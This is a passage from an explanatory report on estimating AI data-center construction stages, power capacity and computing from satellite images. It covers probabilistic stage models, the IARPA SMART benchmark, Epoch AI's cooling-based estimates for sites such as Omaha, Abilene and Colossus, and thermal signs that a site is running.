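The hazy image therefore raises the probability from 39 to 66 percent, although an analyst who saw it alone might have discarded it for its poor quality.

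A cloudy image is equally likely at every stage, so the likelihoods cancel out. The program therefore gets the same answer whether it includes a cloudy date or skips it, and it needs no special rule for missing dates. The probabilities still change as time passes. If the next image comes 15 days later and is cloudy, the chance of a roof rises to 74 percent because builders have had more time to start.

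Now suppose that a clear image on day 60 is 20 times likelier without a roof than with one:

| Day | Image | Chance of a roof before the image | After the image | After looking back from day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear, bare frame | Not applicable | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | Hazy, favors a roof 3 to 1 | 39% | 66% | 13% |
| 45 | Cloudy | 74% | 74% | 15% |
| 60 | Clear, favors no roof 20 to 1 | 79% | 16% | 16% |

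The last column comes from a second calculation that runs backward through the series. The model assumes a roof is never removed, so a hall that probably has no roof on day 60 probably had none on day 30 either. The backward calculation is useful for reconstructing a site's history, but someone watching a site live has only the figures from the first calculation. A record should keep both sets of figures so that a revised label isn't mistaken for a change at the site.

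The model can also account for stages that no image captured. Suppose that framing lasts 60 days on average, roofing lasts 30, and cloud hides the site for 90 days after an image of the bare frame. The hall then has about a 22 percent chance of still being at the framing stage, a 17 percent chance of being at the roofing stage, and a 60 percent chance of having passed through roofing unseen to a later stage.

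### Where the model goes wrong

The exponential formula assumes that a stage still under way is as likely to end on its first day as on its fiftieth. Builders need time to put up a frame, so early transitions should be rarer than the formula predicts. A common remedy is to split a stage into several hidden steps. If framing consists of four steps averaging 15 days each, the average is still 60 days, but the chance of finishing within 30 days falls from 39 to 14 percent. The same hazy image then raises that chance to only 33 percent, instead of 66 percent. An analyst who quotes the 66 percent figure should also state the pattern of durations it is based on.

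The model also treats the errors in different images as independent, but a pale concrete slab can look like a roof in every 10-meter image. If five images each favor a roof 3 to 1, multiplying the ratios gives 243 to 1. A program starting from even odds would then report a roof with over 99 percent confidence, even though all five images contain the same error. A single sharp image or a shadow measurement would help more than another five images of the same kind.

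Estimated progress can increase just because time has passed. In the simple version of the example, 120 days of unbroken cloud after the bare frame would raise the chance of a roof to 86 percent, even if the owner had run out of money and stopped work. A separate "halted" stage helps, as does printing the date of the last usable image beside every probability. The rule that cloudy dates add no evidence also fails if the mask rejects finished roofs more often than bare ground, because a rejected image is then weak evidence of a roof.

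Strict ordering causes further trouble when a site changes in ways the list of stages doesn't allow:

- **Demolition.** If the chance of moving backward is zero, no number of new images can raise it. A program that is certain the hall is complete will keep calling it complete after it's gone. If it is slightly less than certain, it may conclude that the earlier images were wrong and the hall never existed. Allowing a 0.1 percent chance of demolition fixes this. Three independent clear images, each 20 times likelier without the hall, would then raise the probability of demolition to 2, 29 and 89 percent in turn.
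- **Extensions.** A completed hall may get a new wing. Moving the whole building back to "framing" would erase its completion date, so the wing should get its own series.
- **Several buildings.** Since each building has its own stage, it also needs its own model, though the pace of the first hall can inform the expected pace of the next.

Equipment such as substations needs separate treatment as well, because it can appear at almost any point, even before the hall, as at Ajman.

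### Neural networks that use the dates

Someone has to choose the stages, durations and likelihoods in a hidden Markov model, but a neural network can learn similar patterns from labeled series of images. It first converts each image into a list of numbers and adds a list that encodes the date. Without the date, the network couldn't tell whether two images were taken 10 days or six months apart.

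Many of these networks use *temporal attention*. The network gives each image a score, s, for its relevance to the question, then turns the scores into weights:

weight of image i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The sum includes only the usable images, so a cloudy one gets no weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three images get weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the first is cloudy, the other two get 73 and 27 percent. The weights always add up to 100 percent, even when the best evidence is missing. A network will become less certain in such cases only if it learned to during training, for example from many series with gaps.

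Attention lets a network use details that are lost when each image is labeled separately, such as a shadow that gets longer as a wall rises. It also works with any number of images. But the network needs many labeled series for training, and it can learn misleading shortcuts from them, such as associating snow with halted construction because work happened to stall at the training sites in cold regions. It can also return an impossible sequence of construction stages unless its designers add a rule about their order.

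Some networks that take several images as input don't use the dates. *AI in Satlas* describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that processes the three most recent Sentinel-2 images of each place separately, then keeps the highest value of each feature across the three. A cloud in one image does little harm, because a feature it hides may be strong in another. But the result doesn't depend on the order of the images, so this step can't distinguish a hall being built from one being demolished. A demolished hall can also stay on the map until newer images replace the ones that show it.

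Labeled construction series are scarce, so developers increasingly pretrain a model on a huge collection of satellite images, often by having it predict hidden parts of the data, and then train it further on a small labeled set. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) discuss two pretrained models in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*. SkySense, from 2024, learns from sequences of optical and radar images. OlmoEarth, from 2025, learns from several types of Earth-observation data, including series over time. Both produce general-purpose features, so a user who wanted to label roofs or chillers would still need examples of those stages and a test of the result.

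Ramirez and colleagues are adapting a language model that can read images. Their software labels the images "Image 1" and "Image 2" and can add the dates, because nothing would otherwise indicate to the model that they show the same place at different times. The model can then answer questions such as whether a site has moved from clearing to construction. So far they train it on single images and pairs, and they describe the dataset and training method but report no performance results.

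### The IARPA SMART program

The largest public effort to label construction over time is SMART, a program run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. SMART used heavy construction as a first test of whether software could follow human activity across images from different satellites. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues describe the program's design in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*.

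The program's main dataset has 1,174 construction sites and 516 examples of other changes, such as golf courses and solar farms, that software should not report. They are in 25 regions worldwide, and the labels cover January 2014 to August 2021. Each site is larger than 8,000 square meters, or 80 Sentinel-2 pixels. The median site has 35 labeled observations, and construction takes about two years on average. If the observations are spread over that time, they are about three weeks apart on average.

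The four phases are no activity, site preparation, active construction and post construction. The program wanted finer phases but found that people couldn't label them reliably worldwide from the available images. This is a serious limitation for data centers, because "active construction" covers everything from the foundations onward. Even if a classifier had a perfect SMART score, an analyst couldn't use its output to determine whether a hall had a roof.

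A fifth label, "unknown," always covers the gap between the last observation in one phase and the first in the next. Like a date bracket, it marks when the change could have happened without implying an exact day.

Two independent groups annotated the same 50 sites (20 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard) to check the labels. Their agreement on phases and site boundaries, adjusted for chance, was substantial on average. They still disagreed in some cases, so a classifier trained on these labels will learn some of the annotators' errors.

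SMART scores a program on three tasks. For finding sites and for labeling phases, the main score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of reports that are right) with *recall* (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The measure for dates is the average number of days between the true and estimated start of each phase. The last task is to predict when an unfinished project will end. Goldberg and colleagues wrote that early results showed that both phase labeling and end-date prediction were difficult. Ratto and colleagues published an evaluation of site search and phase classification in 2025.

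Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, describe a system that the software company Kitware built for the program. It works in two passes:

1. It merges the images from each satellite type into yearly median composites and searches them for construction at 10 meters per pixel. It then discards candidates smaller than 7,200 square meters or larger than 8 square kilometers.
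2. At each remaining candidate, it uses all available WorldView images, which are much sharper, and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of each month. It labels the phase on each date at 2 meters per pixel, and gives no weight to missing or poor pixels.

This division uses composites well, because a yearly composite is enough to show that a field has become a building, and the second pass goes back to single images for the dates. But the system sets the start date at the first observation labeled "site preparation" and the end date at the last one labeled "active construction," so one wrong label at either end can move a date by months. A hidden Markov model would often correct that error.

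Crall and colleagues report that the system's F1 score for finding sites rose over 18 months, both in the training regions and in regions the program had withheld. Features from a pretrained model helped, and the benefit seemed to last even after they removed those features and trained the system on ordinary color images, though they call this observation preliminary. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* says the team beat its targets for detecting construction by the end of the program's second phase. This is a developer's account of its own work, and it concerns finding sites, which is easier than dating their stages.

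Smartflow, BlackSky's system for the same program, uses two networks. According to McVicar and colleagues, the first extracts spatial features from each image separately, and the second combines those features across ten dates. The system then produces a map for each date showing the probability of construction at every pixel. It draws random subsets of dates from the beginning, middle and end of each series, which should expose it to uneven gaps, but there are no published error rates to show how well it handles them.

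### What a two-date test shows about ambiguous sites

Most other public tests use far fewer dates than SMART. Goldberg and colleagues note that earlier activity datasets typically had two to five observations of each event. SMART is therefore the closest public benchmark for labeling construction stages. A smaller test in *Vision–Language Models in GeoAI Systems*, by Gollapalli, Reich and colleagues, gives useful figures on unclear images.

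Researchers gave a vision-language model pairs of SPOT satellite images from 2021 and 2023 and asked whether abandoned industrial land had been redeveloped. People had already labeled the pairs. On 110 pairs from a group where change was rare, the model was right 98 percent of the time. On 129 pairs from the most ambiguous group, it was right 72 percent of the time, and it reported a change at 36 percent of the sites where nothing had changed.

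In an earlier test on 2,112 ambiguous sites, the researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first two let the model decline to answer, which it did in 26 and 17 percent of cases, respectively. Its answers were right 51 and 67 percent of the time. People had labeled 56 percent of the sites as unchanged, so always answering "no change" would have beaten the first set of instructions.

The third set required the model to answer yes or no. The paper gives two accuracy figures for it, 49.8 and 71.6 percent, which should be identical if the model never declines to answer. The test is therefore poor evidence that forcing an answer improves accuracy. The paper also reports that the model mistook some cleared land for active construction and missed some early-stage projects. These errors suggest a problem with forcing an answer, and "unknown" is usually a better entry in a site history than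 a guess.

### Testing a classifier fairly

Images of one site taken a few weeks apart look similar. If some go into the training data and others into the test, a program can score well by recognizing the site. The test should use whole sites, and preferably whole regions, that the program has never seen. SMART withholds 8 of its 25 regions for this reason. A test on data centers should also withhold all sites belonging to some owners, since a program that has learned to recognize Amazon's standard hall may fail on Microsoft's.

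This mistake is especially easy to make with pairs of images. Ramirez and colleagues turned 21,837 images into about 2.3 million pairs. A site with 250 images can supply 31,125 pairs, while a site with three images supplies three. Splitting the pairs at random would put the same images in both the training and test sets, and a few well-photographed sites would dominate the score.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. In the SMART labels for Sentinel-2, active construction accounts for 61 percent of the observations with a known phase, so a program that always answered "active construction" would be 61 percent accurate. Reporting F1 for each stage would reveal the problem, because the program would have an F1 of zero for every other stage.

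Labels and dates need separate scores. A program could label 34 of 35 images correctly and still misdate a project by a year if its one error came early in the series. The dating score should include the average error in days and whether the estimates tend to be early or late. It should also include the number of sites the program failed to date, since otherwise the program could improve its average by skipping hard cases.

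The true dates are uncertain as well. If a roof is known only to have appeared within a 25-day bracket, guessing the middle of the bracket gives an average error of about 6 days, assuming every day is equally likely. Such data can't support a claim that a classifier's average error is 2 days. The midpoint is also a good baseline, since a complicated program that can't beat it doesn't improve the dates.

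The probabilities a program states should be checked separately. Among all the cases where it gives a 66 percent chance of a roof, about 66 percent should turn out to have one. With 100 independent cases, anywhere from 57 to 75 roofs would be consistent with that. Images of the same hall are not independent cases, so the test needs many different buildings rather than 100 images of five halls.

The most relevant test for cloudy places is to take a site with many clear images, remove some of them and see how much the results worsen. For example, a tester could cut a series from 35 images to 17, then 8, then 4, and record the dating error and stated confidence each time. Copying the pattern of cloudy dates from a real rainy season would be better than removing images at random, which would make the test too easy because real clouds block several images in a row.

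Crall and colleagues, McVicar and colleagues, and Janosov do not report such a test. Removing images at random would not realistically simulate archive gaps either, because those gaps can affect some construction phases more than others. When Ramirez and colleagues tried to retrieve the Sentinel-2 images behind the SMART labels, they recovered 82 percent of the labels for active construction but only 55 percent of those for post construction. A program trained on the recovered images would have relatively few examples of finished buildings.

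### Evidence at AI data centers

None of the systems described here has a published validation on AI data centers. SMART's construction types include factories, warehouses and offices but have no separate category for data centers, so any in its regions would be counted within a broader group. Its labels end in August 2021, before construction began on most of today's frontier sites. Janosov's study covers large data centers, though not specifically AI ones. It tests for vegetation loss but does not assign construction stages or check its break years.

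Good results on warehouses may carry over to the clearing, foundation and roof stages of data center construction, which look similar on both kinds of site. They are weak evidence of performance on the later stages, where the analyst has to recognize chillers and generators. Those stages matter most for estimating when a data center could start running.

A small validation could be useful. If a program dated the start of roofing to within 30 days at 45 of 50 halls not used to develop it, its measured success rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 percent. Finding the true dates is harder, because public timelines of these sites often come from the same satellite images the program would use. Building inspection records, contractors' logs or photographs from the ground would provide an independent check.

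## Estimating power and computing capacity

The cooling equipment outside a data center has to remove the heat from the chips, so it limits how much power they can use. Epoch AI uses one model to get from cooling units to megawatts and a second to get from megawatts to chips. The first is more closely tied to what satellite images show.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's procedure has five steps:

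1. Identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different formulas.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one. For cooling towers, also measure the size of the fans and the ground that each unit covers.
3. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted these formulas to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a *cooling overhead* to get IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment alone uses.
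5. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get the power capacity of the whole facility.

Steps 4 and 5 as formulas are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, a cooling overhead of 1.2 and a peak PUE of 1.4. Together the chillers can remove 120 megawatts, which allows 100 megawatts of IT power (120 / 1.2) and 140 megawatts for the whole facility (100 × 1.4).

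Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. The 1.4 is roughly the average of two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers of at least 30 megawatts and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia chips. Google's reported PUE of 1.09 for 2025 is an annual average, and cooling takes more power on the hottest days. Assuming 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of facility power from the same images by 17 percent.

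The procedure requires visible fans, so Epoch AI does not apply it to Amazon's standard building. This is a large exception because Amazon owns the largest known AI data center by IT power, the 1,037-megawatt campus in New Carlisle, Indiana.

### Google Omaha, checked against a permit

Epoch AI's main worked example is Google's data center in Omaha. Its methodology describes a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. It then compares this with a permit that allows 144,480 gallons of water per minute to circulate through the towers. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

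144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. However, the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) assigns the 144,480 gallons per minute to 14 towers in two buildings, with two fan cells per tower and 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. Seven towers would account for half of that flow, which corresponds to about 106 megawatts.

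The most likely explanation is that the 210.5 megawatts also covers both buildings and the description leaves out the second set of towers. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Google Omaha*, lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, which fits 105 megawatts of cooling far better than 210. Cleanview's *Omaha* gives the first building a capacity of 87 megawatts, which also fits the lower figure better. The model matched the permit if this explanation is right, but it was off by a factor of two if it really produced 210.5 megawatts from seven towers.

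Even the lower figure implies a cooling overhead of 1.33 (105 divided by 79), which is higher than Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google. Either Google installed more cooling than the building needs at full load, or Epoch AI departed from its defaults for this site.

### The wrong type of cooling in Wisconsin

Epoch AI's researchers first mistook the rows of large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers. Based on that, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they considered unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were *air-cooled condensers*, which blow air over closed coils and evaporate no water.

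The two are hard to tell apart by their fans. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, slightly wider than those in Omaha. Each Omaha fan handles about 7.5 megawatts of heat. If all 172 fans serve the first building and capacity rises with fan area, treating them as cooling tower fans gives a cooling capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, close to Epoch AI's mistaken result.

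Evaporation lets a cooling tower remove much more heat with the same airflow. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts per fan, compared with nearly 6 in Omaha. The page bases that figure on company disclosures, regulatory filings and estimates of which chips Microsoft had available, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods.

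Estimates for this site were high for some time. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that each building would use around a gigawatt, but warned that its Fairwater figures were more speculative than most. The current estimate for the first building is about half that, with facility power between 440 and 520 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

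An analyst who finds large fans should look for a description of the cooling system before choosing a formula, because counting the fans more carefully would not have prevented this error. Microsoft had publicly described a closed loop that it would fill once, which rules out towers that constantly lose water. Drone images can also show the equipment from the side.

### How accurate the cooling model is

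Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. In other cases with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

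Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the reference data used in these comparisons, so they are not an independent test of its accuracy. The largest error was higher before the tuning, and a model tuned to known sites will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

Epoch AI's overall accuracy figure is 80 percent within a factor of 1.4. For an estimate of 100 megawatts of IT power, this means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

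A separate research group has tested a similar method on ordinary buildings. Barth, Menberg and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, estimated the capacity of air-cooled chillers from the number of fans and that of cooling towers from the ground they cover. They then compared the results with known capacities:

| Equipment tested | Error in the total | Average deviation, weighted by size |
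|---|---|---|
| 36 air-cooled chillers at a German research campus | 7.7% too high | 18.5% |
| 596 cooling towers in Manhattan | 23% too high | 48% |

The chiller result is encouraging, but the largest chiller tested had a capacity of 1.2 megawatts, and chillers at AI data centers can be bigger. Estimates for cooling towers above 16 megawatts were generally too high. The Omaha towers are just below that size, at about 15 megawatts each. Epoch AI also uses fan diameter for its tower estimates, which may make them more accurate.

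Barth and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of 51 percent for a typical single building but only about 2 percent for all of Manhattan, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out across thousands of different units. A data center usually has rows of identical units, so the errors cancel much less. If the formula overestimates one chiller by 30 percent, it does the same for all 100 of them.

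Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, provides a check on Epoch AI's model. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* recorded 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 on August 22 and estimated the same capacity. SpaceX, which now owns the site, later reported in a stock market filing that this first cluster had about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power." Epoch AI assumes this figure covers only servers and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for 239 megawatts of IT power. The cooling estimate was therefore about 16 percent too low, well within the factor of 1.4.

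By June 2026, the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, while the figures in the filing implied 946. A second estimate, from the power equipment on the site, gave about 900. Epoch AI used the 946-megawatt figure from the filing.

A rough cooling estimate can be enough to challenge a large capacity claim. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Doubling that figure to allow for the worst error gives 700 megawatts, still well short of a gigawatt.

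### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Some report the capacity directly, and others are estimates from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, so the highest is 37 percent above the lowest. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy value, which is below the range's midpoint of about 165.

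In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been handed over. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats the resulting average of 103 megawatts per building as IT power because it matches a figure that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project, so both figures may come from the same source.

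The Oracle figure is also easy to misread because it leaves out cooling and losses. At 147 megawatts per building, the same six buildings have a facility capacity of 882 megawatts. A reader who compared the two totals without knowing about this difference might conclude that a third of the site was missing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that reported capacities for the Stargate sites are inconsistent, and it uses total facility power throughout.

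Backup generators can provide a cross-check on power estimates. Air quality permits list their number and size, and owners often install enough to run the whole site at peak load. That is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, so a low total generator capacity no longer means that the site is small.

Substation capacity also limits how much power a data center can draw from the grid. The first two Abilene buildings have a 200-megawatt substation, which Epoch AI considers enough for both, although their combined facility capacity would be 294 megawatts. They would have to run below capacity or take some of their power from the gas plant on the site.

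### Cooling and substations at Colossus

The images of xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, give a much wider range. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave about 200 to 500 megawatts, and considers this in line with a published capacity of 300. A published capacity of 220 or 480 would also have fallen within that range, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model works.

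In September 2025, workers at the site were also removing some of the air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers. By February 2026, the site had disconnected or removed all the chillers, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An analyst who added up every unit visible in October 2025 could have counted both the old system and its replacement. During the changeover, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts, then restored the higher figure in November.

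The substations give a separate estimate. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an annotated satellite image showing an 8-megawatt substation northeast of the building and a planned 150-megawatt one to the northwest. A third substation later appeared to the southeast. It covered about as much ground as the northwestern one, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts.

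The utility's figures support this. In May 2025, it reported that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, of which 142 came through the new northwestern substation and 8 through the older one. The utility was building another substation to supply the additional 150 megawatts xAI had requested. The federation made its comparison using an image from October 2025, after the utility had published these figures, so the comparison was not blind.

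The comparison was also unusually easy because the same utility supplied the same customer through two similar substations and had published the capacity of one. Elsewhere, a large substation may have unused space for transformers or serve other customers too.

The substations indicate a grid supply of 300 megawatts, which can differ from the data center's capacity. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus has 340 megawatts of IT power, based mainly on the reported number of chips. With Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 476 megawatts. Gas turbines on the site could cover some of the difference between that and the grid supply. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, gave its capacity as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, close to the 230,000 in Epoch AI's count.

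### From megawatts to chips

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power includes power for the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.14, using Nvidia's reference design for a large cluster and advice from experts. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but the method requires the number of chips, which owners seldom publish.

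Usually the calculation has to run the other way:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI calculates a server overhead of 1.53 from the specifications. Multiplying this by 1.14 gives 1.74, so each watt used by an AI chip requires another 0.74 watts for the surrounding computing equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility draws 2.44 watts for each watt used by the chips.

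One building in Abilene shows how the formula works. Nvidia's B200 chip uses up to about 1,200 watts in this system. With 103 megawatts of IT power, the number of chips is

103,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 49,000

Epoch AI's page assumes about 50,000 chips. Reports often call these "50,000 GB200s," which can be confusing because a GB200 is a module with two B200 chips. Taken literally, that would mean 100,000 chips and about 209 megawatts, twice what the building can support, so comparing the chip count with the power estimate reveals the mistake.

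The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

One H100 equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most large training runs use. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the building has around 125,000 H100e. Real training runs achieve less than this theoretical maximum.

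The type of chip is the weakest part of this calculation because it can't be identified from outside the building. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips each company has bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. Some of the purchase estimates come from studying data centers, so Epoch AI leaves those out to avoid circular reasoning.

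A revision in November 2026 shows how much this inference matters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the estimate of its IT power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, an error that images of the cooling equipment could not have revealed. The revised estimate assumes a mix of four types, including Nvidia's much slower H20.

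### Capacity, consumption and chips present

A site may draw much less power than its cooling equipment allows, and it may hold fewer chips.

At Abilene, the third building appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment by January 15, 2026, but Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until May 23. During those four months, an estimate based only on the chillers would have included about 100 megawatts of computing that may not have been running.

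A working data center can also have empty racks. For Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent, so a building planned for 100,000 chips counts as having about 76,000. The occupancy figure comes from a report about the wider area, and images can't confirm it for any one building.

Idle time and maintenance lower average consumption even when the racks are full. Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 284 megawatts for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. At the 60 to 80 percent of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical, its average draw would be between 170 and 230 megawatts. An analyst who divided the average draw from an electricity bill by the peak power of a chip would therefore undercount the chips.

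### Why the same power supports more computing each year

Newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha show the effect clearly because it assigns every building there the same 79 megawatts of IT power:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | Computing added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
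| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

The whole site has about 840 H100e per megawatt now and would have about 2,290 in the 2028 projection. The increase from the first building to the last is much larger, about tenfold, because the site average includes the older chips. The last two rows are uncertain because construction of those buildings had not begun by May 2026 and the figures depend on chips that Google has yet to install. If Google later put the newest chips into the first building, that building's computing power could increase several times over without any new cooling equipment that would show up in satellite images.

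Sites that are operating at the same time also differ widely:

| Site | IT power | Computing | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 270 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Colossus | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 810 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e | 1,400 |

Lake Mariner uses about as much power as Wuhu but, by Epoch AI's estimate, has more than five times the computing capacity because it runs on Google's recent TPU v7. Multiplying a site's megawatts by the worldwide average computing capacity per megawatt would therefore overstate the capacity of most Chinese sites and understate that of the newest American ones.

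The trend also affects any detection limit expressed in megawatts. If searches miss sites below 10 megawatts, the limit discussed earlier, a site just under that size could hold about 5,000 H100e with the chips in Omaha's first building, 14,000 with those in the third, and 51,000 with those projected for the fifth. To keep the hidden capacity at 5,000 H100e, searches would have to detect 1-megawatt sites by 2028, and the chillers at sites that small look much like those of a hospital or a supermarket.

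## Judging whether a site is running

The amount of cooling a site has installed limits how much power it can use, but a chiller looks the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off. A finished building changes little from one optical image to the next. Parked cars show only that people are on site, and those people may not run the computers. In the October 2025 image of Colossus, taken more than a year after the data center opened, the Federation of American Scientists identified a lot next to the parked cars as probable storage for construction work.

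Some other signs are more direct, but none of them proves that AI chips are computing.

| Sign | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor above a cooling tower | The tower is removing heat | Warm, dry air can hide the vapor, and air-cooled chillers produce none |
| Gas turbines with pipes and cables attached | The site could make its own electricity | Whether anyone has switched them on |
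| Hot turbines | They are burning gas, or were very recently | How much power they are producing |
| Warm chillers or transformers | The equipment is carrying a load | Whether the load is chips or a test |
| Nitrogen dioxide downwind | Something nearby is burning fuel | Which source it is and how much electricity it makes |

A data center can give off heat without doing any computing, commonly because it is being tested. Before a hall opens, engineers often check its cooling with *load banks*, large electric heaters that stand in for the computers. The chillers on the roof would then be warm even if the hall held no chips.

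### What a thermal camera measures

Software converts the infrared radiation that a thermal camera records in each pixel into a temperature. For a solid surface, the total radiation per square meter is

radiated power = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε is the *emissivity*, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the material radiates. The camera can't measure ε and T separately, so the software has to assume a value for one to calculate the other.

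Most of the heat from the chips leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera barely detects. Satellite thermal cameras use wavelengths that pass through air, because otherwise they couldn't image the ground. The camera therefore records the chiller's fans, coils and metal casing rather than the warm air above them.

These surfaces are a poor guide to how much heat the chiller is removing, because that also depends on the airflow:

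heat removed per second = kilograms of air per second × 1,005 × temperature rise

A chiller giving off 2 megawatts of heat warms the air passing through it by about 10°C if its fans move 200 kilograms of air per second, but by less than 7°C if they move 300. It looks cooler at the higher fan speed even though it gives off the same amount of heat. A cooling tower is even harder to judge by temperature because much of its heat leaves in water vapor.

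A cold thermal reading can be more useful than a warm one. If every cooling unit on a large hall is as cold as the surrounding air, as SynMax's drone images showed at the Nebius campus, the hall is almost certainly not running at scale, because its heat would have to leave through those units.

### Sun, roofs, wind and season

At noon in summer, the sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so a roof of 100 by 300 meters receives up to 30 megawatts. A white roof that absorbs 30 percent of this takes in 9 megawatts, and a dark one that absorbs 90 percent takes in 27. All of that heat goes into the surface the camera sees, so recoating the roof could change a daytime thermal image more than switching on the computers.

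Roof material also affects the reading. If the software assumes an emissivity of 0.95 for a 20°C roof whose emissivity is actually 0.90, the roof will appear 3 to 4°C too cold at the long wavelengths Landsat uses, ignoring any radiation it reflects from the sky. HotSat-2 uses shorter, mid-wave infrared wavelengths (SatVu, 2026), where the error is only a little over 1°C. But by day, mid-wave cameras also pick up reflected sunlight, which can make a shiny roof look hot.

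Wind cools the surfaces without changing the load inside. In winter, many sites can cool their water with outside air and switch off some of the refrigeration, so fewer warm chillers in January than in July may reflect the weather rather than a drop in computing.

A dispute over what warms the land around data centers shows how easily construction can be mistaken for operation. Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge and colleagues used satellite data to estimate that data centers warmed the land around them by 2°C on average and by up to 9°C in some cases. The Uptime Institute notes that their analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems. The blogger Andy Masley thinks the warming is almost certainly due entirely to the building's surface, and that any other large building would have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports similar criticism from independent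 researchers.

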